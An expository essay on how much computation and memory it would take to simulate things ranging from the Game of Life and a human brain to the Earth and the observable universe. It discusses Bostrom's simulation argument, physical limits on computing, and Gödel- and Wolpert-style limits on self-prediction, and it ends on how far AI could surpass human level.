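LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China, came first in the TOP500 ranking in June and November. It performs 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the ranking's standard test, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It also leads on a second test that is closer to real physics simulations, in which processors spend much of their time waiting for data. On that test it performs 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1% as many.

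AI data centres perform more operations per second, but on less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, can perform 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, which is enough for much of the arithmetic in AI models but too coarse for most physics. According to TOP500 (2026), LineShine's score is for double-precision numbers, which have about 16 significant digits.

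The gaps between these machines and a simulated universe are easiest to express in tenfold increases. A computer 1,000 times as fast as LineShine would be three tenfold increases ahead. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since 2024, so a tenfold increase has taken about two years.

### A toy universe and a box of galaxies

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a universe that takes very little computation to simulate. It is a grid of squares, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. Counting the neighbours and applying the rule takes roughly 10 operations per square, so a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares takes about 10^7 operations per step, or 10^10 for 1,000 steps. The program stores one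 bit per square, plus a second copy of the grid while it computes the next step.

A laptop can do this in seconds, and with perfect fidelity, because the squares aren't made of anything smaller.

Astronomers have to leave out nearly everything when they simulate galaxies. The largest cosmological simulation that includes gas is Frontier-E, which ran on the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee. It followed four trillion particles, more than 15 times as many as earlier simulations of its kind, according to *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere and colleagues, 2025). Storing one position and velocity for each particle takes at least 8 × 10^14 bits. For scale, a machine that sustained 10^18 FLOP/s for a week would perform about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

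Each particle represents a huge amount of matter. *OpenCosmo* (2026) describes a companion run, with gravity but no gas, that had two trillion particles in a cube about 15 billion light-years across. At the average density of the universe, each particle has the mass of about 2 billion Suns. The Milky Way, including its dark matter, would be roughly 650 particles.

The simulation therefore contains no individual stars or planets. It uses approximate formulas, called subgrid models, for processes too small to represent with particles. *Modeling Galaxy Formation in Cosmological Simulations with CRK-HACC* (2025) describes these models, which researchers adjust so that the simulated galaxies have realistic masses. Even at this level of detail, the cube covers less than 1% of the volume of the observable universe.

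### One human brain

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the answer. Carlsmith most trusts the method of counting the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. For example, a brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and each signal takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to model, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

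Another method starts with the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match a human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. LineShine has the processing power of about 2,000 brains if each requires 10^15 FLOP/s, but it would take more than 400 LineShines to match one brain if the requirement is 10^21.

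These figures are for matching a brain's performance with the right software, not for simulating its molecules. Memory could also be a bottleneck. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes, or about 10^17 bits, to store the strengths of all its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so the program regenerated the anatomy at every time step.

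### Every human life so far

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimated what it would cost to simulate the mental lives of all the people who have ever lived. The estimate assumes 100 billion people, 50 years of life each, 30 million seconds in a year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain:

- 10^11 people × 50 years × 3 × 10^7 seconds = 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of life
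- at 10^14 operations per second, 1.5 × 10^34 operations
- at 10^17 operations per second, 1.5 × 10^37 operations

Bostrom gives the range as 10^33 to 10^36 operations, which is about 15 times too low at both ends. The mistake hardly matters to the argument, which allows for errors of several orders of magnitude. Bostrom says that a hypothetical computer with the mass of a large planet, performing 10^42 operations per second, could do the whole computation in one second with less than a millionth of its power. With the corrected upper figure, it would need 15 millionths.

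LineShine would take much longer. At 10^15 operations per second for each brain, it would need about 2 billion years.

The estimate is so much lower than Lloyd's 10^120 because Bostrom's simulation leaves out nearly all of the universe. It needs only enough of the surroundings to keep the simulated people from noticing anything wrong. The inside of the Earth can be missing, and distant stars can be little more than points of light. When somebody looks through an electron microscope, the program fills in what they should see. If it makes a mistake, the operator can edit the person's memory or rerun the simulation from a few seconds earlier.

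Computers inside the simulation are an exception, because their users can check the results. Bostrom says the program may have to track them continuously, down to individual logic elements, and that this could eventually take more computation than simulating the brains.

Simulating the world's AI chips element by element could already take about as much computation as simulating everyone alive. In January 2026 those chips were equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Together they could perform about 3 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second. Eight billion brains at 10^15 operations per second each come to 8 × 10^24, about 270 times as many. But a single 8-bit multiplication uses hundreds of logic elements, and simulating each element could make up the difference.

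### The simulation argument

Bostrom used these estimates to argue that at least one of three statements is true:

- Almost no civilisations at our level survive long enough to build such powerful computers.
- Almost none of those that do are interested in simulating people like their ancestors.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

If 1% of civilisations reach that stage, and each of those runs an average of 1,000 simulations of a history like ours, then there are 1,000 simulated histories for every 100 original ones, and about 91% of people with such experiences are simulated. Most of these people are simulated unless either the percentage of civilisations or the average number of simulations is extremely small.

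The argument assumes that a program with the right structure would be conscious, which some philosophers reject. Bostrom suggests dividing one's confidence roughly evenly between the three statements, rather than concluding that we live in a simulation.

Bostrom's argument is about civilisations that can turn planets into computers, not about human-level AI. A computer that performs 10^42 operations per second would be almost 24 orders of magnitude faster than LineShine. Bostrom also cites Eric Drexler's design for a machine the size of a sugar cube that would carry out 10^21 instructions per second. Colossus 2, a data centre that uses 946 megawatts, achieves a roughly similar rate.

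### Why quantum physics is so expensive

Bostrom considered it obviously infeasible to simulate the entire universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics. Part of the reason is that the computation needed for exact quantum simulation on an ordinary computer grows exponentially with the number of particles.

A coin on a table shows either heads or tails, so one bit describes it, and 300 bits describe 300 coins. A quantum particle with two states, such as spin up and spin down, can be in a combination of both. Describing it takes two numbers, each of which determines the probability of finding the particle in one of the states. Two particles need four numbers, for up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. The particles generally can't be described separately, because the result of measuring one may be linked to the result of measuring the other.

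Each extra particle doubles the count, so *n* particles need 2^*n* numbers:

| Particles | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 50 | about 10^15 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 |

Simulating 50 particles takes about 18 petabytes of memory, roughly the working memory of a very large supercomputer. A computer with ten times the memory could handle only about three more particles. Simulating 300 would require storing far more numbers than the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe.

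Physicists can often get useful answers with much less computation, because distant particles in many materials are only weakly linked. But simulations based on the most fundamental laws still cover only tiny volumes. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) notes that simulations of the forces between quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, covered only "femto-sized" volumes. A femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre, about the size of a proton.

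In 1982 the physicist Richard Feynman proposed avoiding this problem with a computer whose parts obey quantum mechanics. Such a computer can represent 300 two-state particles directly with 300 two-state parts, called qubits, instead of storing a list of 2 × 10^90 numbers.

Lloyd showed in 1996 how a quantum computer could simulate any system in which each particle directly affects only a few others. The computer divides time into short steps and applies the interactions one after another. A row of 300 particles that affect only their neighbours has 299 interactions per step. Shorter steps make the result more accurate but require more operations.

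However, nobody can read out all 2 × 10^90 numbers at the end. Measuring the qubits gives one result for each, so researchers have to repeat the simulation many times to estimate an average. Real qubits are also prone to errors, and correcting them takes many extra qubits. Most importantly, a quantum computer needs at least enough qubits to hold any state the simulated system can be in. It avoids the exponential growth in resources, but an exact simulation of something the size of a universe still needs a computer of comparable capacity.

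### Physical limits on any computer

Physics limits how little energy a computer can use, how fast it can work and how much it can store, so better engineering can't increase computing power forever.

Rolf Landauer derived the energy limit. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 or 1, into a single known state, which reduces the computer's entropy (roughly, the number of ways its parts could be arranged). Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the computer must release heat into its surroundings. The minimum heat per erased bit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

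Colossus 2 uses about 4 × 10^-13 joules per 8-bit operation, or 150 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This leaves a lot of room for improvement, though each operation erases many bits.

Carlsmith also uses Landauer's limit to cap the brain estimate. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second at body temperature. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this method conclusive but thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

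The limit also constrains Bostrom's planetary computer. If the computer were a solid ball the size of Jupiter and erased one bit per operation, it would have to run at about 1,100 °C to radiate its heat away. Its builders could lower that temperature by spreading the mass over a larger area or by using reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits except as needed to correct errors.

Hans Bremermann used quantum mechanics to derive a limit on computing speed. Changing a system's state faster takes more energy, and a kilogram of matter contains a fixed amount, given by *E* = *mc*². Dividing this energy by Planck's constant, *h*, gives about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. A later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin allows at most 4*E*/*h* changes per second from one distinguishable state to another, or 5.4 × 10^50 for a kilogram. Parallel processing doesn't raise the total, because if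 a computer divides its energy equally among a million processors, each one runs a million times more slowly.

Jacob Bekenstein's limit on storage comes from black holes. A black hole's entropy depends on its surface area. If an object held too much information for its size and energy, dropping it into a black hole would reduce total entropy. The most that a region of radius *R* and energy *E* can hold is:

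2π*ER* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits

Here *c* is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere of radius 10 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

### The observable universe

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied these limits to everything we could have observed since the Big Bang:

1. Multiply the average density of matter, about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, by *c*² to get the energy in each cubic metre.
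2. Multiply by the volume, roughly (*ct*)³, where *t* is the age of the universe, about 10^10 years.
3. Divide by ħ to get the maximum number of operations per second.
4. Multiply by *t* to get the total so far.

The result is about 2 × 10^119, which Lloyd rounds to 10^120 because the calculation ignores factors such as 2π. Lloyd estimates memory from the entropy the universe would have if all its matter turned into radiation, which gives about 10^90 bits. If gravity can also store information, the figure might rise to 10^120 bits, but physicists would need a quantum theory of gravity to be sure.

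These are the most operations and bits that all the matter in the universe could have provided. Lloyd argues that they are also the fewest a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. Whether a computer inside the universe could do this is a further question.

Waiting longer wouldn't remove the limit. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, which puts distant matter permanently out of reach. *Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) finds that the future computing capacity available to anyone is therefore finite, and comparable to Lloyd's total for the past.

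*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) gives a much lower figure of more than 10^80 FLOP/s for simulating every atom in the observable universe in real time. That is only about one operation per atom per second. Programs that simulate molecules usually use time steps of around 10^-15 seconds, so even a crude simulation would need at least 10^95 FLOP/s.

### Vazza's energy calculation

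In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Vazza asked whether someone in a universe with our physics could be simulating us. Vazza used Bekenstein's limit to count the bits and Landauer's limit to calculate the energy needed to write them. Vazza assumed the computer runs at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the present temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. This assumption is generous because erasing bits takes less energy at low temperatures.

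| Simulation | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy to write them once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | 1.6 × 10^-35 metres | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 joules |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10^-35 metres | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.55 × 10^52 joules |
| Earth, coarse | 1.2 × 10^-23 metres | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 joules |

The smallest detail in the first two rows is the Planck length, at which current theories of space and gravity stop working. Simulating the universe at that scale would take about 3 × 10^30 times all the energy in the observable universe. Simulating the Earth alone would require converting about 140,000 Suns entirely into energy, then supplying roughly as much again for every time step.

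The low-resolution simulation of Earth would need only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. Vazza chose this resolution because physicists have detected extremely energetic neutrinos, which can pass right through the planet and have wavelengths of about 1.2 × 10^-23 metres. Vazza argues that a coarser simulation would conflict with those observations.

The problem with the coarse Earth is speed. Light crosses such a small distance in 4 × 10^-32 seconds, so one second of simulated time takes more than 10^31 steps. Vazza imagines the densest possible computer, a black hole about a nanometre in radius. It would still need between 1.3 million and 95 million years to simulate one second. (The paper puts the lower figure at 14 million years, but the 4.2 × 10^13 seconds it is based on are 1.3 million.)

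These results depend heavily on their assumptions. Bekenstein's limit is the most information a region could hold, which can be far more than is needed to describe what is there. Lloyd's estimate for matter and radiation is 10^90 bits, compared with Vazza's 10^124. At Vazza's temperature, writing 10^90 bits once would take only about a ten-thousandth of the energy in the observable universe. The shortage of energy to start the simulation therefore comes from counting every bit that space could hold. Storing 10^90 bits would still use every particle in the universe.

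Vazza accepts that a less detailed description can be far shorter, and once estimated that roughly 10^17 bits could describe the large-scale pattern of galaxies. But Vazza considers it implausible that a full simulation could save several orders of magnitude.

More than 99.99999% of the updates in the coarse Earth simulation would change nothing. Each simulated second takes about 4 × 10^82 operations, because the simulation updates 1.65 × 10^51 bits more than 10^31 times. By the Margolus–Levitin limit, all the energy in the Earth's mass allows at most 3 × 10^75 changes of state per second. Vazza also tried a time step of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. With that step, a simulated second would take a few hours at most, but it would require power comparable to a quasar's.

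### Would a simulator need all that detail?

Vazza's neutrino argument doesn't work against a simulation like Bostrom's. The neutrinos rule out a coarse Earth only if the program has to simulate their paths through the planet. It could instead generate the detector readings directly, which would take almost no computation. Vazza jokes in a footnote that the simulator would have to produce fake data to keep astronomers busy.

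Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics*. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a blog post announcing a response in that journal, calls Vazza's paper technically impressive but says it doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise. The 2026 preprint *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis … from a Biological Point of View* proposes computing events only when they matter to an observer, which would greatly reduce the computation needed.

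Another reply is that the computer might be in a universe with different physics. Lincoln Cannon points out in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* (2025) that Vazza knows nothing about such physics. Vazza agrees and compares us to characters in *Pac-Man* trying to work out the laws of our universe from inside their maze.

Vazza tested universes with the same equations as ours but different constants. A program generated a million of them by varying six quantities, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, over 40 orders of magnitude. In some, a computer could run the coarse Earth in real time using power equivalent to the output of one nuclear reactor. The constants had to differ from ours by orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether life could exist in such universes.

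This reply is a good defence of the idea that we might be simulated, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to simulate a universe from within ours, because an AI built on Earth would have to work with our physics.

### How far short are today's computers?

The table is based on the assumption that simulations with computation listed per second have to run in real time, and that the others have to finish within a year. The first Earth row uses Lloyd's method, with roughly ten bits for each of the planet's 10^50 atoms.

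| Simulation | Operations | Memory in bits | Tenfold increases over LineShine | Tenfold increases over Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life, 1,000 steps | 10^10 | 2 × 10^6 | None | None |
| Frontier-E | Up to about 10^24 | At least 10^15 | None | None |
| One brain's abilities | Probably 10^15 per second | About 10^17 | None | None |
| All human lives so far | 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 | About 10^27 for 8 billion brains at once | 8 to 11 | 5 to 8 |
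| Earth, from its energy | 3 × 10^75 per second | About 10^51 | 57 | 54 |
| Earth, Vazza's coarse version | 4 × 10^82 per second | 1.65 × 10^51 | 64 | 61 |
| Observable universe, whole history | 10^120 | 10^90 | 94 | 91 |

If a brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s, LineShine would be almost three orders of magnitude too slow, while Colossus 2 would be fast enough if 8-bit numbers were precise enough. The figures for the universe and for the Earth's energy assume a quantum computer. An ordinary computer that had to store the full quantum state would fall much further short, because each additional qubit would double the memory it needed.

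Simulating the Earth would also take an enormous machine. A one-kilogram computer working at the quantum speed limit would be 10³² times as fast as LineShine, but still 10²⁵ times too slow to simulate the Earth in real time, if the computation required is estimated from the Earth's energy. To close that gap, the computer would need as much mass as the Earth.

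## Can a computer simulate the universe that contains it?

A computer can't store every possible state of the universe that contains it, because a part has fewer possible states than the whole. It may be able to store a short description of the universe's laws and starting state instead. In some imaginable universes, a computer could work out an exact past state of everything, including itself. But no computer, however powerful, can reliably predict everything about its own future.

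### Can a computer simulate any physical process?

The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer, one that can run any program, can perfectly simulate every finite physical process. This claim, called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, extends the older Church–Turing thesis, which concerns only calculations a person could do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) treats the older thesis as a special case of Deutsch's principle, since a person with a pencil is a physical system.

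The best evidence for the principle is that the known laws of physics allow computers to calculate what will happen, or at least how probable each outcome is. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, points out that nobody has proposed an experiment in which scientists would know the full starting state of an isolated system but no computer could, even in theory, calculate what they would measure. Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, also sees no obstacle in principle to simulating the part of the universe from which we can receive signals, which he models as about 10^122 qubits.

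Theorists have come up with exceptions, but these are contrived. A Zeno machine, for example, would do its first operation in half a second, its second in a quarter, its third in an eighth and so on, completing infinitely many in one second. It could find out whether any program ever stops by running it. But its speed would have to grow without limit, and under the Margolus–Levitin theorem its energy would too.

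### Gödel, Turing and Penrose

The best-known doubter is the physicist Roger Penrose, whose argument relies on a theorem about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check every proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent and covers basic arithmetic, some true statements in its language have no proof in the system. He constructed a statement that amounts to "This statement has no proof in this system." A consistent system can't contain a proof of it, because that proof would lead to a contradiction, so the statement is true.

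Turing's proof about the halting problem is similar. Suppose a program called Judge could always determine whether any other program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that runs Judge on Contrary's own code. If Judge's answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if it is "runs forever", Contrary stops. Judge is wrong either way, so Judge cannot exist.

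The two results are connected. If a formal system proved only true statements and could settle whether any given program stops, a computer could solve the halting problem by searching through the system's proofs. No computer can solve that problem, so any formal system that proves only true statements must be unable to settle whether some programs stop.

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that people can see that Gödel's statement is true even though the system can't prove it. He assumed that every machine is "a concrete instantiation of a formal system" (quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, 2025) and concluded that minds are not machines. Penrose developed the argument and proposed, with Stuart Hameroff, that brains use a non-computable quantum process. If that is right, the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is false, because a brain is a finite physical system.

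The argument's weak point is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and a program can work that out too. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the argument assumes that insightful people can intuit the consistency of many formal systems. They can do this for simple systems, but one that matched a human mathematician would be enormously complicated. Even experts misjudge much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege, for example, trusted a set of axioms for arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell pointed out that they led to a contradiction.

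### Counting states

Even if every physical process is computable, a computer inside the universe has limited memory. A memory of *M* bits can be in 2^*M* states, and a universe of *N* bits can be in 2^*N*. If *N* is larger than *M*, at least two states of the universe must correspond to the same memory state, so the computer can't tell them apart.

For example, suppose a universe has 4 bits and 3 of them belong to the computer. The computer's memory has 8 possible states and the universe has 16, so each memory state has to represent two states of the universe on average. Making the computer bigger doesn't solve the problem. A computer that used 99% of the 10^90 bits in Lloyd's estimate would leave out 10^88 bits, and each memory state would have to represent an average of 2^(10^88) states of the universe.

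The argument rules out a computer that can store any state of its universe exactly, but not a simulation that omits detail or an exact simulation of something smaller than the computer. A computer made from well over half of the universe might have room for an exact copy of the rest.

### Universes with short descriptions

There is also a loophole, because a universe with simple laws and a simple beginning may never reach most of its possible states. For example, a Game of Life grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares can start with only five live squares, in a cluster called the R-pentomino. The cluster grows into a sprawling pattern that takes 1,103 steps to settle.

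Storing the whole grid takes a million bits, but the positions of the five squares take only 100 bits, the step number 11, and the rule 18 (one for each combination of a live or dead square with zero to eight live neighbours). Those 129 bits, plus a short program to interpret them, determine every square on the grid. Such grids are rare, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible grids. Fewer than 1 in 500 of all possible grids have a description even 10 bits shorter than the grid itself.

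Our universe might have a short description too, since its known laws are compact and its early state was very smooth. But if quantum events are truly random, the laws and the starting state determine only probabilities. A description of what actually happened would also have to include the outcomes of those events, which could make it enormously long.

A short description doesn't provide quick answers either. To find the pattern at step 1,103, a computer generally has to work through the earlier steps, and it needs a million bits to hold the grid. A computer with less memory could work out one square at a time, recalculating earlier squares whenever it needs them instead of storing them. But each square depends on nine squares one step earlier, and each of those depends on nine more, so tracing one square back 40 steps takes about 10^38 look-ups. At one look-up per operation, LineShine would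 need about 2 trillion years.

### A machine that does the opposite

Suppose a computer has to print at noon whether a lamp will be on a minute later, but the printer is connected to the lamp so that printing "on" switches the lamp off and printing "off" switches it on. Whatever the computer prints will be wrong, even if it has a faster processor or a perfect simulation of the room.

A second computer whose prediction stayed secret could be right every time. The paradox arises only if the prediction affects the event. Such an effect is hard to avoid when a computer has to predict the whole universe, because its output is part of what it has to predict.

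*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extended this problem to every device that predicts, observes or remembers. Such a device has a setup, such as a computer's program and data, and a yes-or-no conclusion. It can infer a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?"

Wolpert proved that every device has at least one yes-or-no question it can't reliably answer. "Will your answer be no?" is an example, since "yes" and "no" are both wrong.

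Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both infer each other if people can set them up independently. Suppose they could, and someone sets up device A to answer whether B concludes no, and B to answer whether A concludes yes. Either conclusion by A then leads to a contradiction. If A concludes yes, B must conclude no, which means A doesn't conclude yes. If A concludes no, B must conclude yes, which means A concludes yes.

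Wolpert's proofs don't depend on the laws of physics or on how much computing power the device has. They hold even for a device that can solve the halting problem, or one that gives its answer after the event. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore see the entire future. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong in a limited sense, even about a deterministic universe.

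Adding a second intellect to answer the questions that defeat the first doesn't help, because Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, treats the whole group as one device, which has an unanswerable question of its own. However, for any given quantity, some possible device could infer it. The theorem therefore shows that no device can answer everything, but it doesn't show that any particular fact is beyond every device.

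### A universe that simulates itself

Wolpert's later work seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the 2024 paper, Wolpert proved that a universe can simulate itself if its laws are deterministic and computable, it contains a universal computer whose memory can grow whenever necessary, and everything outside the computer has a finite number of possible states.

Self-simulation sounds impossible, because the simulated universe has to include the computer, which is running a simulation that includes the computer, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) raises the related problem that if simulated beings build computers and run their own simulations, the outermost computer has to supply the computing power for every level.

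Wolpert deals with the self-reference by using the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938. It guarantees that a program can make use of its own complete code without having to contain an endless series of copies. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of programs that print themselves. The trick also works in English:

Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

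Anyone who follows the instruction will produce exactly those two sentences. The text needs only one copy of itself because the same words serve first as an instruction and then as material to print.

Wolpert applies Kleene's theorem to the task of computing the state of the universe at 3 p.m., given that the computer started with a particular program. The theorem guarantees that some program performs this task when the particular program is itself. Somebody would have to load that program into the computer, along with the starting state of everything else. The program would then be certain to finish and to output the state of the whole universe at 3 p.m., including the computer's own state at that time.

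A computer can't finish simulating the 3 p.m. state of the universe that contains it by 3 p.m. If it did, its memory at that moment would have to contain a full description of both the memory and its surroundings, so the description would have to be longer than itself. By a later time, such as 5 p.m., the memory can have grown enough to hold a description of the smaller memory it had at 3 p.m.

One of Wolpert's examples shows how this can work. A computer starts with a copy of the initial state of its surroundings and is then cut off from them. It calculates how they change and adds the results to its memory, along with notes on the state of its own processor.

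| Moment | What the memory contains | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surroundings at the start | Not yet a description of the universe |
| 2 | The same, plus the processor and surroundings at moment 1 | The whole universe at moment 1 |
| 3 | The same, plus the processor and surroundings at moment 2 | The whole universe at moment 2 |

The old contents of the computer's memory are still there and serve as their own description, so the computer doesn't need to copy them. The description of moment 2 contains a description of moment 1, which contains only the starting data, so there is no infinite regress. Wolpert regards this method as a mild form of cheating, and it describes the universe only at certain moments. The general theorem covers any moment chosen in advance.

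This result doesn't contradict the counting argument, because Wolpert's computer can always get more memory. Our universe may not allow that. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2025) notes that a universe with about 10^80 atoms can't contain an infinite memory tape. If the reachable universe holds a fixed number of bits, a computer made from some of them can't output every possible state of the whole. It could simulate itself and a small part of its surroundings, or the whole in less detail, which Wolpert's definition of a "universe" permits.

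Quantum physics may be another obstacle. According to the no-cloning theorem, nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so it may be impossible to load the exact state of the surroundings into the computer. Wolpert leaves this question open.

### Why Wolpert's two results are compatible

The self-simulating computer finishes at 5 p.m. with a correct description of the universe at 3 p.m., so it can answer "Was your screen blank at 3?" But it can't correctly answer "Will your answer at 5 be no?", because that question is about the answer itself, and both yes and no would be wrong.

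The self-simulation succeeds because it never has to describe a state that contains its own finished output. Working more slowly would not be enough to exempt it from the 2007 theorem, which also covers answers that come after the event. The computer also can't use the simulation to predict what it is about to do, because each moment has passed by the time its description is ready.

### Does Gödel's theorem rule out a simulated universe?

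A stronger claim comes from four physicists, including Lawrence Krauss. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no computer anywhere could simulate our universe, even one outside it. Their argument has five steps:

1. A computational theory of everything would be a formal system, with axioms from which physicists could derive space and time.
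2. The system would have to be consistent and include arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in its language would have no proof.
3. These statements correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a particular black hole.
4. A complete account of reality therefore needs something non-algorithmic. The paper adds an "external truth predicate", which marks statements as true in a way that no program can reproduce.
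5. Any simulation is an algorithm and would leave these truths out, so "our universe is definitely not a simulation".

The second step is a fair use of Gödel's theorem, but Faizal and colleagues support it with a misstatement of a result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. They write that every statement above a certain level of complexity is undecidable, but "*n* = *n*" is trivial to prove even if *n* consists of a million random digits. Chaitin actually showed that a formal system can't prove, for any particular string of digits, that the shortest program that produces it is longer than a certain limit.

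The third step has a gap. The paper defines a true statement as one that is true of the whole numbers, so Gödel's theorem guarantees only unprovable truths about arithmetic. To draw a conclusion about black holes, somebody would have to translate statements about numbers into statements about physical objects. *What Syntax Cannot See* (2026), which also discusses Gödel's theorem and theories of everything, acknowledges that this translation is necessary but doesn't attempt it. A commenter on Denkenberger's forum post *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) quotes a similar objection to the use of Chaitin's result.

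Faizal and colleagues cite undecidable problems from physics, such as whether a material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But the proof that this problem is undecidable concerns an idealised material that extends forever. Given enough time, a computer can calculate the energy levels of any finite piece to whatever accuracy is needed.

The fourth step comes close to assuming the conclusion, because no program could fully simulate a universe containing a truth predicate that no program can compute. The paper's main support for the claim that our universe contains one is the Lucas–Penrose argument, which relies on a doubtful assumption about consistency.

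The biggest problem is the fifth step. In *Provability vs. Execution*, a published comment on the paper, Redden (2025) objects that the paper confuses what a system can prove with what a computer can carry out. The Game of Life can imitate any computer, so no program can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But working out a pattern's next state only requires counting each square's neighbours, so a laptop can run the pattern without first determining whether it will settle down.

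The Game of Life also directly tests the argument. Its patterns can encode arithmetic, so every consistent formal theory of the game leaves some truths about it unproved. If unprovable truths made a world impossible to simulate, nobody could simulate the Game of Life, but ordinary computers simulate it perfectly.

Rejecting the argument doesn't show that we live in a simulation. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) uses undecidability more modestly, conjecturing that no general method could determine whether we do.

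Redden also explains that physicists could defend the claim that no algorithm can simulate the universe only by finding a process whose next state depends on the answer to an undecidable question. The quantum process that Penrose proposed might qualify if it exists, but nobody has yet observed such a process.

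## How far above the human level could AI go?

No known law of physics limits AI to the human level, and in mathematics AI has already passed every individual person. How far it could go in other fields is much less certain. That depends on how much room for improvement each field has, and on whether AI can speed up research more than its growing difficulty slows it down.

### Is the human level a natural stopping point?

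Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. Our ancestors' brains took millions of years to become good enough for farming and writing. People then built cities and computers within about ten thousand years, which gave evolution little time to improve brains. If the human level is just the point at which civilisation became possible, it is unlikely to be the highest level possible. Human brains also had to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, limits that don't apply to a data centre.

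The history of game-playing programs fits this argument. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, kept improving past the level of the best human players. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Language models could be different, because they learn largely from human writing, and a perfect imitation of people would be no better than people. But predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A chemist can report a result after a year in the laboratory, while a model predicting the next word of the report has to guess the result without doing the experiment. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, which rewards any correct solution, even one that no person would have thought of. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a construction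 that specialists found completely unfamiliar, which suggests that learning from people doesn't limit a model to human ideas.

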